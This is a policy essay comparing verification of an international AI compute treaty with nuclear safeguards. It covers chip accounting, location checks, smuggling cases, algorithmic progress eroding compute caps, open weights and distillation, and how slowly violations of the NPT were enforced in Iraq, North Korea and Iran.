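Inspectors could test a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 elsewhere and put dummies in their place. If inspectors test 300 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 100 chips have been replaced, they need to test about 3,000 for the same chance.

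It is harder to say how many missing chips would matter. There is no AI equivalent of the 25 kg, because a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. If a prohibited model takes *C* operations, each chip performs *r* operations a day, and the developer is willing to wait *t* days, the number of chips needed is

*n* = *C* / (*r* × *t*).

An Nvidia H100 can perform at best about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. To train a model in 90 days, a developer would need about 130 of these chips if training took 10²⁴ operations, and about 13,000 if it took 10²⁶, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. Newer chips are faster, so each generation reduces the number needed. Inspectors could therefore tolerate small losses of chips if the limit on training were high, but would have to track almost every server if it were low.

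Between inspections, a timing test can help to verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Run from a server in Singapore, the test could rule out that a chip was in China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km away. The test is less useful near a border, and it fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine.

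A basic version of this technology is already in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department (Prokerala, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). It uses server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026).

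Congress may go further. In late 2026 it was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for showing whether anyone had diverted them. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, although its own announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe.

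The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. This omission is serious because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to replace missing ones. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of borrowing.

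### What inspectors could learn about the work

A register would show who had enough chips to train a frontier model, but not who was training one. Inspectors could find out some of this without reading anyone's code. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they already know how much computing each customer uses. Inspectors could use those records to estimate the largest model a customer could have trained. Sastry and colleagues add that training a model and running it for users leave different patterns. For example, a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly works on data stored nearby.

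More precise checks would need new technology. Chips could keep a tamper-proof record of their work, which the developer could later use to prove that a training run was as small as declared. Such methods were at an early stage when Sastry and colleagues wrote about them. None of the measures Nvidia announced in November 2026 monitors what the chips are doing.

Even a perfect record of the computing used to train a model would not show what the model could do. One training run might produce a customer-service assistant and another of the same size a system for designing pathogens, and some dangerous specialised models need little computing. Inspectors at an enrichment plant, by contrast, can swab a surface and learn the uranium's enrichment level from a few particles.

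### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input that governments can reliably withhold, and gains strategic value incrementally.

They observe that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses throughout the economy and is not itself a weapon. It might help someone make a weapon, but so might a physics degree, and governments do not control degrees the way they control weapons.

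They accept that chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the supply. But they think export controls on AI can at most cause a delay. They describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Smugglers have moved chips in large numbers, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, slightly less advanced chipmaking is already spreading, and better algorithms can reduce the need for chips.

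Finally, even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an old AI model does not. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to aircraft carriers and electricity, whose value to a country depends on their quality and quantity. They allow that superintelligence might be different, but consider that ambiguous and unproven. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies.

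The strongest objection is that chips are useful for so many things. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States can therefore supply reactors on condition that the buyer does neither. AI has no such dividing line, so a chip treaty would have to either interfere with legitimate business much more than the NPT does or allow large data centres and try to police what happens inside them.

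The claim that AI depends on no input that can be withheld is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with a technology that depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries mine uranium. The difficulty of enriching it has held most of them back. The nuclear chokepoint is thus largely a manufacturing skill, like the AI one, and it too has weakened as more countries have learned the skill.

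If AI's value rises gradually, a few thousand smuggled chips do much less harm than a smuggled bomb, so controls can be useful without being perfect. But governments would find it harder to agree on a limit or mobilise against a violation, because no single extra chip would matter much.

### How close could verification get to the nuclear standard?

The best replies to Horowitz and Kahn are in earlier work by Baker and by Sastry and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and so few companies supply it. Two people cannot use a chip's full capacity at once, whereas a paper or a model file can be copied endlessly. They do not claim that controlling computing power would be enough. They acknowledge, for instance, that chips emit no radiation that would reveal them at a port, and that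 once a model's weights are published, other people can run it without the chips needed to train it.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking chips would mostly be no harder than what nuclear inspectors already do. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were, so there is precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres, though states might object. States have also allowed inspectors near sensitive centrifuges under strict precautions, which is a precedent for inspecting data centres where they might fear for their secrets. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

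Baker's conclusion applies only to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. It also depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a modest verification system that they can strengthen later. The IAEA's safeguards grew this way, covering only research reactors at first, then all declared plants, and much later undeclared ones.

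By the end of 2026, the second preparation was further along than the first. Nvidia's software and the bills in Congress could become the modest beginning that Baker had in mind, although they serve American export law, not an agreement with China. Fleet Intelligence also covers only a small fraction of the millions of AI chips in use. And Nvidia makes money from the sales it is checking, whereas a treaty would need inspectors with no financial interest in them. In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the company had kept selling to customers after learning they were diverting chips, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

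### What the smuggling cases show

The evidence on smuggling partly supports Horowitz and Kahn. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes four American prosecutions between November 2025 and October 2026, with eleven people charged and two guilty pleas. The smuggling method was similar to that of Khan's network. In each case, a front company bought the chips legally, the paperwork named a buyer who never received them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent them on to China.

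Other cases suggest that the total is much larger. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, mentions an American indictment in March over servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, which would contain about 1,000 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager its central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation also found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

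At about $31,000 per chip, $974 million would buy about 31,000 H100s. That is more than twice the 13,000 needed to carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, if one buyer could assemble them in one place. But $974 million is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's annual sales, which exceed $200 billion. Leaks of this size are tolerable if the aim is to keep China's total computing power below America's, but they would defeat a treaty that had to prevent every unapproved large training run.

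These cases are not quite a fair test of a treaty, however, because American export controls try to deny chips to a country whose government wants its companies to have them. If China joined a treaty, it would have to register chips and help find missing ones, just as NPT members have to account for their own uranium. The cases are better evidence of what would happen if a rich state stayed out of the treaty, or joined and cheated.

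### A supplier that changes its mind

The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked best when its members agreed on what not to sell. American policy on chips has been less steady. The administration allowed more advanced chips to go to China in 2025, then tightened other controls in 2026. At the end of May it confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, in any country. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), a gap in enforcement may have let these subsidiaries buy chips without licences for the 18 months before that, although officials dispute that the gap existed.

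Unlike enriched uranium, chips can be used from another continent. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, for example. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this problem in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. The bureau also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

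Rented computing power is easier to control than smuggled chips in one respect, because the owner of a data centre can see how much a customer uses and cut off access, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. A treaty might therefore work better if it let restricted countries rent computing power under supervision instead of pushing them into the black market.

Its rules also have to cover chip factories, because a Chinese company can design an advanced chip and have it made abroad. The November rule gives foreign manufacturers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This puts the burden of proof on the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies, where a treaty should also place it.

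### Can China make its own?

The supplier countries' leverage will shrink as China's own production grows. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips with older equipment, at higher cost and with more defects. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government hoped it would by 2028.

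The smuggling cases suggest that China was still short of good chips in 2026, since buyers would be unlikely to smuggle chips they could easily buy at home. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that the foreign monopoly is temporary. But it could last several more years, which is a long time in AI, and a country that has made a working chip in a laboratory is still far from producing millions of reliable ones.

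### Uranium and chips compared

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but only about a dozen states can enrich it | Raw materials are common, but very few companies can make the best chips |
| Detectability | Particles can reveal past work to inspectors, though a bomb's worth of metal is small and easy to shield | Large data centres show up through their size and power use, but a shipment looks like ordinary electronics |
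| Civilian demand | Steady for reactor fuel, very small for weapons-grade material | Enormous, and for the same chips that a banned project would use |
| Substitutes | Plutonium, which also requires distinctive plants | Older chips in larger numbers, rented computing and better algorithms |
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 for each dual-use item | One for EUV machines, one dominant chip manufacturer and three main memory makers |

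Chips also have the advantage of aging, which the table leaves out. Hidden uranium-235 will still be usable in a thousand years, but hidden chips fail or fall behind newer ones within several years. A registry that started with only new chips would therefore soon cover most of the world's useful computing power, as long as nobody could build an unregistered factory.

Chips are easier to control than uranium mainly because they have few suppliers, but that is also the advantage most likely to disappear. If China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers, the United States and its allies will need China in any supplier group, as the nuclear suppliers needed the Soviet Union in 1975.

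## How do better algorithms and copied models change the answer?

Better algorithms and copied models make a limit based on chips much less durable than one based on nuclear material. A uranium bomb still takes roughly 25 kg of uranium-235, but each year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A finished model is also a file that anyone who has it can copy. Dangerous capabilities could therefore spread even if inspectors accounted for every new chip.

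### How fast would a cap have to fall?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the number of operations needed to match a leading 2012 image-recognition model fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

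Language models have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations used in training and *b* is the quality of the methods, including the training data. Models of different sizes that a company trained in the same way share the same *b*, so comparing them gives *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

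If methods improve by a factor of *g* a year, a cap that starts at *L* has to fall to *L*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to hold capability constant. The table uses *g* = 6 and a starting cap of 10²⁶ operations. It also shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, running at full speed for 90 days, are needed to train a model at the cap.

| Years after signing | Original computing that a fixed cap of 10²⁶ is now worth | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s needed |
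|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 6 times as much | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 2 | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 3 | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 |

At about $31,000 each, 13,000 chips cost about $400 million, which few organisations can spend on one project. Sixty chips cost less than $2 million, which thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could spend. Many already have the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A treaty would have to cover more of the other users each year.

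The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Taken separately, two of the Llama families imply fourfold and fivefold rates, and the third implies a twentyfold rate. At a threefold rate, the cap after three years would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. At a twentyfold rate, it would be about 10²², and 16 H100s could complete a training run of that size in little more than a week.

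Uranium enrichment became cheaper too. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced, and they fit in smaller buildings that are easier to hide. But that change took decades, whereas if the cost of AI training falls sixfold each year, it will fall fiftyfold in a little over two years. Centrifuges also did not change how much uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors could keep measuring uranium against the same amount, while AI inspectors would have to keep revising how much computing they treat as significant.

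Revising the limit on computing would be politically difficult. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that such a limit would not pause AI, because methods and data would keep improving. Yet Finke, like most writers on these agreements, is mainly concerned with when to raise the limit. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could stop the Council from making an emergency reduction permanent, and could thus loosen the treaty by refusing to update it. Negotiators could avoid this by including a yearly reduction that takes effect unless both governments agree to suspend it.

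### What Anthropic's models took to train

Recent figures suggest that a cap of 10²⁶ operations would already be too high to restrain some leading models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

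AI safety laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵. By the table's figures, better algorithms would offset that tenfold reduction in a little over a year.

These disclosures alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called them bad news for proposals that rely on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10²⁶. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so both readings are possible, but even Nesov's implies that the computation needed fell to about a third within a year.

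A treaty could try to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to the final product.

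Kaplan would therefore also test finished models, including unreleased ones. This is sensible, but it would give foreign inspectors access to a rival's best systems, which governments would resist much more than a count of chips.

### Would progress slow under a cap?

The table assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one. Barnett (2025) tested a related assumption in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing each took to develop. Half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a cap of eight H100 chips at a time. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

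But half of the improvements may have produced much less than half of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale. Efficiency rose by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, while the gains for developers training small models were closer to the gains from better hardware. If the most valuable methods work only in large training runs, a cap would prevent developers from using them and might prevent anyone from discovering them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even a sudden leap in methods could have limited effect until developers had enough computing power to use it.

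Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new model design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale matters little for the progress that AI companies measure every few months. It would matter more under a falling cap, because developers would have to use ever smaller training runs, where the newest methods may help least. The cap might therefore not have to fall as quickly as the table implies. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains were the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

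A cap on each training run also leaves most research unrestricted. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could spend much of the rest on thousands of smaller experiments that the cap allowed.

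AI is also speeding up the research. Anthropic told investors in autumn 2026 that it might soon reach the point where AI had doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI has already doubled the pace, based on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the table's three years would shrink to 18 months.

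A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. The faster AI takes over research, the less reassuring the slowdown would be.

### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish the weights of their models. On 3 December 2026, the best of these open-weight models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months.

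The real lag is probably longer. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The leading companies also keep their best models private for a while. By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher on its capability index than anything it had released by early December. Even so, a dangerous capability is likely to be available for download within about a year of first appearing in a leading laboratory, unless governments prevent it.

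Some of these capabilities are already available. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring their weapons to anyone. Publishing a model's weights transfers the model to everyone, so an AI treaty meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would need a similar ban. Mozilla notes that the US government considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A broad ban would also stop harmless projects, such as the national model that a Swiss public consortium trained and released. The ban would therefore have to depend on a model's capabilities, which someone would need to test before the weights were published.

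A treaty can do little about models that are already public. Scher and colleagues would limit only large-scale further training of them, which takes enough chips for inspectors to notice. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that control is much harder after a model exists, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it.

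### Stolen weights and proof of deletion

A government or criminal group that can't train a frontier model could steal one. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, and closed models may be similar in size. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit that much in just over two hours.

Nuclear accounting can detect a theft because the owner has less material afterwards, but copying a model file leaves the original in place. The copy may also spread further. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so we should not infer much from the small number of known cases.

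Companies also have to protect their methods. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat securing weights and securing algorithmic secrets as separate problems. A company can limit how much data leaves its network, which makes a terabyte of weights harder to steal, but an employee may be able to remember a useful training method and take it to a new job.

Copying also makes it difficult for a state to return to compliance. After South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors checked that all its uranium was accounted for. If a state trained a prohibited model and later regretted it, it could delete every copy and still be unable to prove that it had. Barnett therefore thinks a treaty must stop dangerous models from being trained. This is much stricter than what the NPT requires, because one successful violation could do permanent damage even if the government responsible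 wanted to undo it.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, attributes part of the apparent efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen to distillation, though nobody outside these companies knows how large that part is.

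Distillation weakens a training threshold because the second developer benefits from the first developer's computing. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could gain abilities from one trained with 10²⁶, and inspectors who looked only at the smaller run would underestimate what the model can do. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

Copying also weakens the NPT+ bargain, because a state could use any answer it receives from another country's model to train its own. India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, exposed a similar weakness in the nuclear bargain. An AI supplier can limit the number of questions or look for suspicious accounts, but a large hospital system might also ask millions of questions for good reasons.

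### Longer answers and scattered training

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computing on each answer. This accounts for part of the advantage that OpenAI's o1 and o3 have over GPT-4o. A threshold that counts only the computing used in training would miss this gain. The gain also casts doubt on the rule, found in the draft by Scher and colleagues, that people may keep using existing models freely, because a model that was safe when it answered in seconds might be dangerous when it worked on a problem for a month. However, Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of computing, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

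Developers might also avoid inspection by spreading a training run over many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly, so companies put them close together. Newer methods let each site work alone and share its results only occasionally. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives some reason to expect they can, because the methods seem to work better as models get larger.

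This weakens rules that require only large clusters to register, because each site might be small enough to be exempt. It also weakens proposals to let data centres serve customers but restrict the links between groups of chips so that the groups cannot train together, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that large-scale training across small sites is feasible, although its cost rises steeply with scale. It recommends that registration rules also take account of a cluster's memory.

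### Can a treaty limit ideas?

If methods keep improving, governments must either keep lowering the cap or slow the research. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need at least some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview researchers, as Scher and colleagues propose, but the researchers might move to a country that refused to cooperate. A government with no secret research programme would also struggle to prove it had none. Inspectors will learn less from interviews as AI systems take over the research, because those systems have no careers to track.

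Nuclear inspectors have had a simpler job because the NPT's safeguards cover material, and the treaty does not forbid anyone to study physics. Governments did try to keep some nuclear ideas secret, with mixed results. In 1979 the United States went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Bomb design is also a narrow subject with almost no civilian use, whereas a better AI training method can make it cheaper to build a translation tool or a system for reading X-rays as well as a weapons model. Restrictions on such methods would affect the everyday work of thousands of engineers and academics, and in many countries they would face challenges under free-expression laws.

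A less intrusive approach is to limit the computing that companies spend on research. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts the share of its computing devoted to improving capabilities from 66 to 20 percent and uses more to serve customers. Auditors would check records of every job. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. Researchers could still think and publish as they liked. But someone would have to decide which experiments improve capabilities, and the limit would do least to slow the many inventions that need only a few chips.

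### Does computing power still decide who leads?

More computing power probably still gives an advantage, which is the best argument for continuing to control chips. Even Kaplan, who thinks a single training run is becoming a poorer guide to capability, calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies with more of it can run more experiments, produce more training data and make better use of methods that work only at large scale. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks.

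The number of chips someone has also limits how widely they can use a copied model. A thief with a few chips can run a few copies, whereas a large company can run many thousands at once. That difference would matter a great deal in a war or a race to automate research.

But staying ahead does not stop others from reaching a fixed level of capability. If the main danger is that one country gains a decisive lead, chip controls could remain useful as long as the leaders have far more chips than anyone else. If the danger is that a small group uses a model to make a pathogen, the group needs only a model that is good enough for the task. Controls on uranium help in both cases, because a group without the material cannot build a bomb.

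As training became cheaper, more of the bystander states would also get a realistic chance of racing, so a treaty that had been shallow for them would become deep.

We can roughly estimate the delay that chip controls would provide. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would exempt from registration, can perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today needs about 800 times as many. If better algorithms cut the computation needed sixfold a year, the model will come within the cluster's reach in about three years and nine months. At a threefold rate it would take about six years, and at a twentyfold rate just over two. These periods would be longer if the best methods don't work at small scale, and shorter if a developer could steal the model, distil it or combine several small clusters.

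## What would trigger enforcement, and would it come in time?

If governments enforced an AI treaty the way they enforce the NPT, the response to a violation would probably come too late. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes caught violations early, but governments then took years to act. This delay was often tolerable because building a bomb also takes years. An AI treaty would need enforcement triggers, which are observable events that members agree in advance to respond to, and the response would have to begin within weeks.

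### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who informs its 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can demand changes, impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states, can veto these measures.

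*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on what powerful states want. Chemical weapons inspectors have the same problem. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can call for an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the convention, but Syria's ally Russia prevented the Security Council from going further.

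An AI treaty that relied on the Council could not punish the United States or China, since each could veto any measure against itself.

### Iraq: a decade of secret work

Iraq was among the NPT's first members. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq tried to enrich uranium in secret. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre about twice a year, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while scientists worked on the secret programme in nearby buildings.

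In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash project to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, which it hoped to finish by April 1991. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but they came only about every six months, so Iraq might have been most of the way to a bomb by then.

Allied bombing stopped the crash project in January 1991. The Security Council made intrusive inspections a condition of the ceasefire in April, and in July the Board found Iraq in violation. This was almost entirely due to Iraq's military defeat. Iraq's nuclear work had not triggered the war, and inspectors might have kept missing that work if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

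The Board did tighten safeguards in response to the failure, but slowly. In May 1997, almost six years after the finding, it approved the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of rules that states can choose to accept. Those that do must also declare activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings to look for traces of undeclared work.

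### North Korea: a clear warning that nobody enforced

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Within months, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

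The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council merely urged North Korea to reconsider. The United States later considered bombing the plutonium plants, but that could have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. In October 1994, the United States and North Korea instead made a deal that froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

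The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and again announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. It claimed that only one day of notice remained, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Finke notes that many NPT members still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, 45 months after the announcement, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

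Inspectors did their job well in North Korea, finding strong evidence of cheating fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Diplomacy held back the plutonium programme for some of that time, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it altogether. The United States and China would be even harder to punish for breaking an AI agreement.

### Iran: from exposure to air strikes

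An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in violation in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Security Council imposed the first sanctions that December, 52 months after the exposure. The delay was partly deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for some of that time.

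Sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then abandoned the limits, and by 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran would need about twelve days.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in violation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where the site is or whether it contains nuclear material.

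Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Before the attack, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 nobody had verified it for 17 months.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two sides were exchanging fire again by September. In November, Trump said the United States did not need a nuclear deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*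 (2026). By then, inspectors had reported regular traffic near the tunnels where Iran probably keeps the uranium.

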